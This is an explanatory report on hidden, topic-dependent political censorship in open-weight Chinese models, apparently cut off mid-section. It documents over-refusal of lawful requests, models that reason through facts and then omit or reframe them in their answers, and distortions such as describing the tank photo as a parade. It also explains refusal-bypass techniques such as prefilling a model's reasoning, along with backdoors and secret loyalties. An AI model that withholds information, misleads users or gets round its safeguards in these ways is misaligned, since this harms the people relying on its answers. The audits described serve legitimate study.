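# Hidden topic-dependent behavior on political subjects in open-weight AI models

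## What it means for an open-weight model to change with the topic

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run, copy or alter it. Some of these models behave differently when a prompt touches certain political subjects. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to help organize a lawful petition in a Canadian city, and it gave them a practical framework. When they substituted Chinese city names and left the rest of the request unchanged, Kimi declined to help and pointed toward officially sanctioned channels.

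The contrast between topics shows what the model does, but determining what caused the difference, or whether anyone intended it, requires other kinds of evidence.

### What a download contains

A language model uses its weights to compute which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. It writes an answer by doing this repeatedly. The developer sets the weights in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text but rather bad at holding a conversation. During post-training, the developer adjusts the weights to shape how the model answers, either by giving it example answers or by rewarding some answers over others. Many recent models also learn to write out their working before they answer, which researchers call a reasoning trace.

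In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) reserves the term "fully open-source" for models released with their code and training data, and notes that most models described as open are only open-weight. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the trained weights but not the text used to train them.

Most people who use these models never download them. They use an app or connect their own software to a company's servers. The company can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It can also run a filter that checks the question or the answer and can block either one. For example, Alibaba's hosted Qwen models can return a content-inspection error instead of an answer.

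Such a filter stays on the company's servers, but a restriction in the weights is present in every copy of the model. The restriction may also carry over to other models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes evidence that the censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, also appears in models distilled from it.

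### The matched-control test

To find out whether a model changes with the topic, a tester needs a matched control: a prompt identical to the test prompt except for the political element. The tester scores the answers to both sets of prompts and subtracts:

D = average score on the topic − average score on the matched controls

If D differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the behavior is topic-conditional. The score can be anything countable, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, the number of key facts present out of five, or the number of security holes in a program.

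Suppose two models each receive ten requests about petitions in China and the same ten about petitions in Canada. Model A refuses eight of the requests about China and seven of those about Canada, so D = 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. Model B refuses six and one, so D = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Model A refuses more requests overall, fifteen of twenty against Model B's seven, but mostly because they concern petitions, whichever country they mention. Model B's refusals depend much more on the country.

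Ten pairs is a small sample, though. If model B's single Canadian refusal was for a request that it also refused for China, then only five pairs show any difference, and in all five it refused only the request about China. Even if the country had no effect, five differing pairs would all go the same way one time in sixteen.

Liu and colleagues ran the test on a larger scale. They wrote 72 political requests for each of three settings (China, a foreign democracy and an invented place), changing only the two city names and the word for the government between settings. Every request concerned lawful, nonviolent activity. They put the requests to ten models in English and measured the share that each group refused.

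| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place | D (China − foreign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 62.1 points |
| Four US-developed | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 22.9 points |
| Two small open-weight (one Chinese, one US) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 14.6 points |

Liu and colleagues included invented places to check whether the models were simply reacting to a place name. They were not, since refusals for Kingsport and Fairhaven look like refusals for Washington and Atlanta. But the researchers counted blocks by a company's filter as refusals, and their experiment cannot separate the effect of the filter from that of the weights. This limits how far the figures apply to a model that someone downloads.

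The US row shows that American developers' models also refused more when the request concerned China, even though those developers have no obvious reason to protect the Chinese government. This may have a harmless explanation. Organizing a petition in Beijing can be dangerous for the organizer in a way that organizing one in Atlanta is not, and swapping place names cannot hold that danger constant. A positive D shows that the topic affects the output, but calling the result censorship requires further argument.

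Matched pairs still work much better than comparing national averages. Liu and colleagues also compared averages, using 58 political and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and US models was 18.4 points wider on the political requests. But randomly shuffling the country labels produced a difference at least that large about 24% of the time, and leaving out two of the US models, GPT-4o and Gemini, eliminated the difference.

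*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will assist with propaganda, uses a looser control. To test whether Chinese models refuse such requests because the content is harmful or because it is political, it includes 50 factually grounded claims that are critical of China. For ten of the nineteen models, compliance was less than 10 points lower on these claims than on benign ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often on the China-critical claims (83%) than on the benign ones (70%). The two sets of claims differ in more than the country, so a drop here is weaker evidence than a drop between matched pairs.

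### Four forms, and why a refusal is the easiest to notice

Refusal is the most obvious form of topic-dependent behavior. When the model declines to answer, the user at least learns that something is missing and can look elsewhere.

An answer can leave out important facts without any sign that it has done so. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reproduces an answer headed "1989 Tiananmen Square Highlights" that describes a New Year festival with 5,000 lanterns, 2,500 performers and 50 types of dumplings. The answer does not mention the protests or the killings. It is also partly invented, since it says the lanterns honor the Year of the Tiger and 1989 was a Year of the Snake. Readers who already know what happened in June 1989 will notice the gap at once, but those who ask because they don't know may miss it.

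False statements are even harder to detect, because the user seems to have learned something. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) includes a test in which Qwen2-VL-7B, a small Alibaba model that can read images, received a photograph of the tank column beside Tiananmen Square in June 1989. The model described a military parade, a square full of spectators and an atmosphere of "celebration and unity", although the avenue in the picture is nearly empty. The test used a single photograph without a matched control, and a weak model might mistake any column of tanks for a parade. Showing the model a picture of tanks in another capital would help to check this.

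The remaining form is degraded work, where the model does an ordinary task worse because of a political detail in the prompt. The evidence for it is thinner. In October 2026 the company Hirundo reported that the security of code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder varied with the client named in the system prompt. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, found no outside replication as of 1 November. If the effect is real, an ordinary user has almost no chance of noticing it. A developer sees only the code written for one client, not what the model would have written for another, and small models write insecure code often enough that another flaw would not stand out.

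Testers who count only refusals can also miss less obvious forms of this behavior. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in outright refusals between China and elsewhere shrank by 42 points, partly because the models deflected more often. They referred users to official channels or hedged so much that they gave little help. Deflections made up 23% of the answers to political requests in Chinese and about 2% in English.

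### Where the behavior could come from

Suppose a model describes protests in Ottawa in detail but is vague about protests in Beijing. The training text may be responsible, because a model trained on censored text can reproduce its omissions. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, with software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, and found that the two assigned different labels to some of the same news headlines. Such an effect can occur without the developer intending it.

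The developer may also have deliberately taught the model in post-training to decline or reframe certain subjects. Chinese companies have a clear motive, because China's rules require providers to restrict content that threatens state power or national unity. But deliberate training can also have unintended effects. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may restrict too much because a forbidden answer would harm them more than a needless refusal, or that safety training on related harms may also affect how the model handles political subjects.

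Somebody may also tamper with a model by training in behavior that its users are not supposed to find. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. A secret loyalty is trained behavior that covertly favors a particular person or organization, called the principal. Somebody working for the developer could tamper with the model, and so could anyone who uses the open weights to make a derivative, which is a model produced from the original by further training, editing, merging or compression. Quantization, a common kind of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

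A black-box audit tests a model only through its inputs and outputs, so it cannot show which of these origins produced a 62-point gap. Very different training can produce models that give the same answers.

Output tests can still eliminate some explanations. The Chinese-developed models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. The researchers also asked the same models, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they correctly labeled such criticism as non-mobilizing 95.2% of the time, so their refusals were not due to an inability to tell criticism from mobilization. Liu and colleagues could not determine whether the cause was training text, a developer's caution or a spillover from safety training. Similarly, Hirundo wrote that it could not tell whether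 anyone had deliberately created the gap in its code results, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), the Chinese edition of the anoni.net article.

Training records would settle most of this, because they would show which texts the model learned from, which example answers the developer supplied and what instructions the graders had. Outsiders rarely see them. If the developer has also released the base model, testers can run the same matched pairs on it. A gap that is already there points to pretraining, while one that appears only in the finished model points to post-training. The comparison is messy because base models answer questions erratically and their training text may include refusals that other chatbots wrote. For a derivative, comparing its weights with the original's shows whether somebody changed them, but not why.

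Another method is a white-box audit, in which testers have access to the weights and the activity inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports an internal feature, a recurring pattern of activity, in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that its authors label "Chinese government alignment". When they turned the feature up, answers changed on a set of 30 neutrally worded questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the status of Taiwan. This is good evidence about the mechanism, but it does not show how the feature got there, since a pattern learned from state media and one trained in by a developer could look much alike. Intent is even harder to establish, and the best evidence for it would come from people and their documents.

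### How public weights can hide anything

A model's behavior can be hidden even when anyone can download the whole model, because the weights are numbers and nobody can read a refusal about Tiananmen Square off them. The largest Chinese open model of each month from January to July 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In practice, people learn what a model does by running it, and they see only what their own prompts bring out. A company that uses a model to sort invoices may never send it a political prompt.

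Some of the behavior is hidden in a stronger sense, because the answer leaves out what the model has just worked through. *R1dacted* (2025) prints a reasoning trace in which DeepSeek-R1 goes over the 1989 protests, the declaration of martial law and the disputed number of casualties, then plans a reply explaining that it cannot give a detailed summary. "Hidden" in this sense describes what someone who reads only the reply can see, and does not imply that anybody set out to conceal anything.

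### How many people use these models

Alibaba's Qwen is the largest family of open-weight models. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported in August that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. This comparison somewhat overstates Alibaba's lead, because the Google and Meta figures cover only 2026 and only Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026) puts Qwen's total on the same basis at about 2.045 billion, with the rest coming from other platforms such as China's ModelScope. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, which inflates the count especially for small models.

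CBS News, in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, names Airbnb and Uber among the American companies that use Qwen. Many others use a model derived from a Chinese one. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen in March. By the summer there were 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 added each day, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. By 1 December there were more than 170,000, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Alibaba had counted more than 300,000 by August. The totals depend on what counts as a derivative, and none can include models whose makers do not disclose which model they started from.

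American developers also build on Chinese models. According to 华尔街见闻's report on Hugging Face's summer survey, most of the US open models with more than 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. The survey also found that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Most derivatives therefore reach hardly anyone, but a flaw in one of the few popular models can reach a great many people.

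## China's rules for generative AI and the tests models must pass

China's government has published a regulation that restricts what AI services may generate, and its standards bodies have published a test with pass marks. These documents answer part of the question of intent for Chinese models because they show the developers' motive, but they don't describe how DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other company trained a particular model.

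### What the Interim Measures require

Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven central government agencies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Article 4 requires providers and users of generative AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. It also prohibits obscenity and false and harmful information.

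The article names no event, person or place, so each developer has to work out how it applies to questions about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan. It also requires providers to make generated content more accurate. An accurate account of the killings in June 1989 might well harm the nation's image, and the Measures do not specify which duty takes priority.

The penalties encourage providers to be cautious. Article 9 of the Measures makes a provider responsible for its model's answers as the producer of the content. Regulators can order providers to suspend their services, and providers face prosecution if their conduct amounts to a crime. The Measures set no specific penalty for a needless refusal.

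Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must also undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert lists another 48 for January and February (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and 72 more for March and April.

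### Whether the rules cover published weights

Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service are exempt. Article 22 counts access through a programming interface as a service, but no article mentions publishing weights. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, by the anoni.net community, also reports finding no provision on publishing weights.

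On this reading, a Chinese lab that only uploaded a model to Hugging Face would have no duty under the Measures to make it refuse anything, though other Chinese laws would still apply. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also run services in China, and the Measures cover those. Such a company could train a restricted model for its own service and publish an unrestricted one, but it would have to do the post-training twice and take a political risk by publishing the unrestricted model.

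Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026) in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* see a real possibility that China will start regulating open-weight releases directly. They are concerned about models helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons, not about political speech.

### The question banks and pass marks

National Technical Committee 260, which drafts China's cybersecurity standards, turned these duties into a checklist in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003. A national standard of the same title, the Standardization Administration of China's GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025.

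Both versions list 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, worded much like those in Article 4. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

The provider compiles banks of questions and tests the model on random samples from them. It also samples the training text. The numbers are the same in both versions.

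| What the provider tests | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in general | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 on the values and discrimination risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 on China and on personal traits such as age | 300 | At most 5% refused |
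| Training text, manual check | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training text, software check | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The bank of questions that models are expected to answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused everything about China would fail. Under the 2025 standard, providers should also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and answer all others.

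But the test enforces this rather weakly. The bank needs only 20 questions on history. If a model refused all 20 and answered everything else in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of the history questions, and the model would usually pass with a refusal rate of about 4%. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from a think tank in Bratislava, adds that the questions are not public and that companies most likely write them themselves. A company can therefore leave awkward questions out of the bank.

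The pressure to refuse is stronger. A refusal counts as acceptable on the political part of the general test because it contains no subversion or harm to the national image, while an informative answer may not be acceptable.

It is harder to tell how strictly officials apply these requirements. The 2025 standard keeps the 90% mark among its main requirements but moves the two refusal rates to an appendix of reference methods. The translators of the Standardization Administration of China's text think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are, because Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

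Regulators added rules in 2026, but no change to these thresholds is known. In June the standards committee commissioned three new or revised standards, including one on the security of AI code-generation services, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly digest. None of the three is a revision of GB/T 45654. Separate measures on human-like companion services took effect on 15 July, and the government's planning commission called for faster work on a general AI law.

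### From pass marks to trained behavior

To pass the tests, a developer can start by screening the training text. Under the standard, it rejects any source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy", and filters the rest with keywords, classifiers (software that sorts text into categories) and manual checks. A companion standard covers training data in more detail. The translators' description of its draft, in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, includes among its aims censoring content that criticizes Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

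Filtering to a 98% pass rate still leaves 20 million failing documents in a collection of a billion. A model trained on that text can therefore learn a good deal about June 1989, as DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace suggests it did. Gaps in the training text cannot explain why such a model states the facts in its reasoning and then omits them from its answer.

That requires post-training. The standard suggests that developers build a set of safety examples and fine-tune the model on it. Annotators label or write replies under rules that should cover all 31 risks, and a reviewer approves every item. Fine-tuning then makes the approved reply more likely for the same question and similar ones, though the developer does not fully control which other questions are affected.

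Preference training can produce less obvious changes. The model writes several answers to one question, human raters or a scoring program rank them, and the training makes answers like the top-ranked ones more likely. The standard requires developers to treat safety as one of the main measures of answer quality during training. If the raters follow this requirement, a bland answer about Xinjiang can rank above an informative one, and the model can learn to leave information out without a written instruction to do so.

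CEIAS reports behavior that might come from this kind of spillover. In its April 2026 test, four Chinese models answered the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to Chinese official rhetoric in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, even when the question concerned Estonia or Australia. The Measures do not require a model to repeat Chinese foreign policy when asked about human rights in Estonia.

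The experiment cannot show that training caused this, because the questions went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, and some hosts may add their own system prompts. The models also differed widely. On questions about political opposition, Kimi failed 69% of the time and DeepSeek 19%, while Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM drifted into official rhetoric much less often overall. All four developers work under the same national rules, so the rules alone cannot explain the 50-point gap between Kimi and DeepSeek.

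### Why a filter is not enough

Under the standard, filters should use a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Adding a word to a list takes much less work than retraining a model, so a developer might see no reason to change the weights.

The main reason is that both versions of the standard define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, and apply the 90% mark to that content. A filter that replaces a bad answer afterward therefore does not improve the score, but better training does. A system prompt may also help, since it shapes the answer as the model generates it.

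When a provider finds illegal content, Article 14 of the Interim Measures also requires it to stop the output and correct the problem by measures such as "model optimization training". Keyword lists alone work badly because they miss paraphrases and block innocent uses of a word.

Developers that wanted Chinese businesses to use their open weights also had a commercial incentive to get the models themselves through the process. The 2024 document from National Technical Committee 260 required any provider building on another company's model to choose one already on file with the authorities. The 2025 standard does not contain this requirement.

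Filters remain useful because model weights go out of date. A model that finished training in March cannot have learned to avoid a scandal that breaks in June, but the scandal can be added to a keyword list within a week. The 2025 standard requires a keyword module for models that run on a user's own device, and regulators announced in July 2026 that seven such services for phones had completed filing, Merits & Tree reports. The module is part of the phone maker's product and does not come with the model weights.

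*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, describes both layers. It rates R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and as better when R1 runs with a "risk control system". The ratings cover safety in general, including requests for explosives, and do not show which political questions either layer handles.

### DeepSeek-R1-Safe, an openly declared case

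In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University announced a version of R1 that they had retrained to avoid political subjects, among other things. DeepSeek had no apparent part in the project. *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the guide that accompanies the model, outlines the method. The developers wrote training examples in Chinese and English, drawing on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". Each example includes a safe reply and the reasoning that leads to it. They trained the model on these, applied reinforcement learning, tested the result and published the weights.

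According to Huawei's figures in Reuters' *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*, the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" against common harms, which include toxic speech and incitement to crime as well as politically sensitive content. Success fell to 40% when testers disguised the request, for example as role-play or in code. Huawei reported an overall score of 83%, which it said was 8% to 15% better than the original R1 and a large Qwen model. It also reported a performance loss of under 1%.

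These figures show that a developer set out to train political avoidance into open weights and said so, but they are weaker evidence of how well it worked. Huawei combined political content with other harms, so the success rate on politics alone is unknown. The reported results also omit the other half of the official test, which measures the share of harmless questions that the model refuses. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first half. The small performance loss does not show whether the model refuses harmless political questions unless Huawei's performance tests included ordinary questions about Chinese politics and history.

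China Unicom, a state-owned telecom company, had already made a different model with the same name. In March 2025, Zhang, Lei and colleagues described in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* how they used about 50,000 examples to retrain R1 and six smaller models distilled from it. Some examples taught safe replies, and others contained ordinary reasoning to keep the models from getting worse at it. Like the standard, the test they used has five risk areas and 31 categories.

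After the retraining, refusals of risky questions rose by 18.39 percentage points, while harmful answers fell by only 1.45 points. Most of the additional refusals therefore replaced answers that the test had not counted as harmful. This is a small example of how training toward a refusal target can eliminate useful answers.

Such refusals don't necessarily reflect political censorship, though. Before the retraining, the six distilled models refused 81% to 89% of the questions under "violation of values" and only 20% to 28% of those on discrimination. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an American model, also refused 84% of the values questions. The official list includes terrorism and pornography under this heading, and developers everywhere train models to avoid both. Zhang and colleagues say their safety examples cover discrimination and infringement of rights, and they do not mention politics.

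No comparable account exists of the political training of the most widely downloaded models. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud certainly knew the test, since both are listed among the organizations that drafted the 2025 standard. This makes deliberate training more plausible, but the examples they used remain private. Regulators may have seen more, because Article 19 of the Chinese central government's Measures requires providers to explain the sources and labeling rules of their training data to inspectors on request. The inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

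## DeepSeek-R1: refusals stored in the weights

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, users of its chat app found that it avoided questions about Chinese politics. The service has filters, which can hide an answer even after nearly all of the text has reached the user's computer. Some people assumed that a filter on DeepSeek's servers did the censoring and that a downloaded copy would be uncensored.

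Journalists who ran R1 outside the app found that it still avoided the same subjects. But the full model has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so some journalists were probably testing the smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from it.

### Testing R1 without DeepSeek's servers

*R1dacted* describes a much larger test of the published weights. The researchers began with 1,965 articles, archived by the news site China Digital Times, that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They drew up 96 sensitive categories, collected questions about them from Reddit and Twitter, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 1,164 more questions.

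The researchers then dropped every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. They had seen OpenAI's o3-mini-high decline about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese political subjects, largely because many of the requests would be harmful in any country. A tester who gave R1 only those prompts could easily have mistaken ordinary caution for political censorship.

Finally, they put the remaining questions to R1 and kept the 10,030 that it censored. They counted a question as censored if R1 skipped its usual reasoning and either refused or recited a stock answer favorable to China. Refusals made up only 2.7% of the total. When they asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 left out that history and replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come.

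To measure how often R1 censors, the researchers ran a second test with 30 new questions in each of 96 categories and counted every result. The earlier figure of 10,030 does not show this rate because they had discarded the questions that R1 answered normally. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that ended in famine. The test had no matched questions about another country, but R1 probably does not usually praise the Chinese Communist Party when asked about other countries.

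The researchers also translated the 10,030 prompts for R1 and gave the English versions to other models.

| Model | Language | Share of the 10,030 prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1 | Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1 | Korean | 81.3% |
| R1 | Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 13.4% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | English | 0.1% (clear refusals only) |

The table does not show that R1 censors more in English than in Chinese, because its score in any other language could only match the English one or fall below it. But the drop in Farsi is too large to be explained by how the questions were selected. R1 gave an ordinary answer to almost four in ten of the Farsi questions, perhaps because its developers put less effort into training it in Farsi.

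The difference between R1 and V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, probably comes mostly from post-training, since the two models share a base model and therefore their pretraining. The researchers chose prompts on which R1 had failed, which exaggerates the difference, but R1 did almost as badly on the fresh questions.

The downloaded version of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the prompts, while Alibaba's chat site censored the same model much more strictly. Unlike with R1, a user could escape most of the restrictions by downloading the model.

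### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

DeepSeek's API returns R1's reasoning trace along with its answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared the two to look for content that appears in the trace but not in the answer. In February and March 2025 they asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive. For each topic they counted how many of its keywords appeared in the trace and how many remained in the answer.

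Twelve topics produced no trace or answer. Four returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight came back blank. For another 72 topics (11.1% of the total), the trace discussed the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. These cases were most common for legal institutions, politics and history, and none involved technology or the environment. Many of the affected topics involved criticism of the leadership or calls for collective action.

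Qiu and colleagues also tested 20 control topics, including global warming and the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, and found no such cases. But the sample is small enough that, if the control topics had the same 11.1% rate, there would still be about a 9% chance of finding none. Comparing the full range of keyword scores gives somewhat better evidence, since the sensitive topics scored significantly lower overall. However, the control topics were not matched to the sensitive ones.

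A second part of the audit is less convincing. The researchers pasted each R1 trace into V3 as a new prompt and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "fact" and "government" often appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's. So did "comment", "dimension", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve", which one would expect if V3 were reviewing the trace as a draft. V3 also censors its answers to some political questions, so its replies are a poor standard for an uncensored answer.

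The prompts went through DeepSeek's own service, so the audit cannot show whether the weights or a filter removed the content. In this audit, counting only outright blocks would have found 12 suppressed topics and missed 72 others.

The rate is still far below the one in *R1dacted*. *R1dacted* collected its prompts with the full R1 and found that the distilled models censored almost none of them, so Qiu and colleagues are mistaken when they suggest that it used distilled models with stricter moderation. The counting method is a more likely reason for the difference. An answer that declares Taiwan an inalienable part of China passes a keyword test because it contains the word "Taiwan".

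The two studies also report different results for R1's reasoning traces. In the audit, R1 wrote an on-topic trace for every prompt that wasn't blocked, whereas its censored answers in *R1dacted* had no reasoning. *R1dacted* does print a trace in which a model goes over the 1989 protests and then plans to withhold the details, but that model is QwQ-32B. The results may differ because the audit's prompts were worded more mildly, or because DeepSeek's service makes R1 start reasoning.

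### Searching for topics nobody thought to test

Testing a model only on subjects that Chinese censors are known to have suppressed would miss refusals on unexpected subjects. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get a list of refused subjects from the model itself. The method, called the Iterated Prefill Crawler, relies on prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of a model's response and the model continues from there. For example, if the tester starts R1's reasoning with "I know that.", R1 can describe the Tiananmen protests even after refusing when asked normally.

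The crawler begins with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and starts the model's response with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes (1)". The model continues the list, and the crawler keeps up to ten entries. It translates any Chinese entries into English and discards any entry too close in meaning to one it already has.

The crawler then tests each new entry without the prefilled words. The model writes six requests for help with the topic and responds to them normally. If it refuses at least half the time, the crawler records the topic as refused. The crawler picks one of the collected entries at random as the starting phrase for the next round, so the search spreads to related subjects. At the end, a language model groups similar entries into topics.

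The separate refusal test is essential because a model that has to complete a list of forbidden topics will produce one even if it has no forbidden topics, and the list may include subjects it discusses freely.

Rager and colleagues checked the crawler against a known answer by running it on Tulu-3-8B, a small open model whose public safety-training data cover 36 topics. Their abstract reports that the crawler found 31 of these within 1,000 prompts, but their detailed table adds up to 30, which matches their reported recall of 0.83. Asking Tulu directly to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so this test alone gives little reason to use the crawler.

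The crawler did much better on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. When the researchers repeatedly asked the model what it refused to discuss, its answers listed familiar harms such as weapons and fraud but not the politically sensitive subjects. The crawler found refusals on Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang, and on human rights, protests, censorship and China's political system. The original Llama model answered requests on these subjects, so the later training must have introduced the refusals.

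This is hard to reconcile with *R1dacted*, where the same 70B model censored only 0.15% of the prompts. The crawler looks for a model's weak points, while *R1dacted* took its prompts from failures of the full R1, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. How the model is run may also matter. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), a study of a smaller distilled R1 model, links normal reasoning to a line break at the start of the trace. Software that inserts this line break automatically might therefore prevent many refusals, in which case two people running the same file could see different amounts of censorship.

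The crawler counts only refusals, but the full R1 usually recites a stock answer instead of refusing, so the crawler could miss topics that get a stock answer. Like other black-box audits, it also cannot show where a refusal came from.

### Thought suppression

Rager and colleagues use the term "thought suppression" for responses in which the model opens its reasoning trace, closes it at once and goes straight to the answer. They measured how well this predicts a refusal in a balanced set of 300 responses from the 70B model. Thought suppression occurred in 96% of the refusals (recall), but only 60% of the responses with thought suppression were refusals (precision).

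If half of the 300 responses were refusals, 144 of those 150 had an empty trace, as did about 96 of the other 150. Some of the 96 would be short, harmless answers. Others would be longer answers that followed the Communist Party's official position, which *R1dacted* would have counted as censored. Empty reasoning may therefore be a more reliable sign of political training than the precision of 0.60 suggests, but *R1dacted* does not report how many responses fell into each group.

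Despite this strong correlation, skipping the reasoning does not necessarily cause the refusal. To test whether it does, Rager and colleagues forced an empty trace on 100 harmless questions that the model normally answered. It refused only three, including one about types of tea and their origins.

They nevertheless argue that thought suppression makes a refusal somewhat more likely. To support this, they compared the model's internal scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of the answer:

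S = (score for "Sorry" − score for "Okay") with an empty trace ÷ the same difference with a normal trace

S averaged 3.43, and the paper takes any value above 1 as a sign that refusal has become more likely. This is valid only if "Sorry" was already ahead. If the difference went from −1 to −3.43, S would also be 3.43, although "Sorry" would have fallen further behind. The three refusals are easier to interpret.

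Making the model reason has a much larger effect. *R1dacted* added the words "Okay, the user is asking", a common opening of R1's normal traces, after the marker that starts the reasoning, and added them again if R1 still skipped its reasoning. R1 then fully answered 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts it had censored. In 202 of the remaining cases, it reasoned at length but still refused or gave a stock reply, and in 13 it simply refused.

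The full answers may not be accurate, but they show that R1 can generate much more text about these subjects than its stock answers contain. R1 may have learned set replies to particular questions that it normally produces at once, which would explain both experiments' results. In that case, starting the reasoning interrupts the set reply, and skipping the reasoning on a question about tea has little effect because R1 has no set reply about tea.

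R1's censorship also depends on the form of the request. The model showed no sign of censorship when the researchers asked it to summarize or translate the deleted Chinese articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. A company that uses R1 only to summarize documents might never see the behavior, even if the documents concern Tiananmen Square.

### How training could teach a model to skip its reasoning

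DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes a training stage that could have stored refusals in the model's weights. The company collected 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe and trained a scoring model on them. It then used this model's scores, together with a separate helpfulness score, in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. The helpfulness score covered only the final answer, but the safety score covered the reasoning as well.

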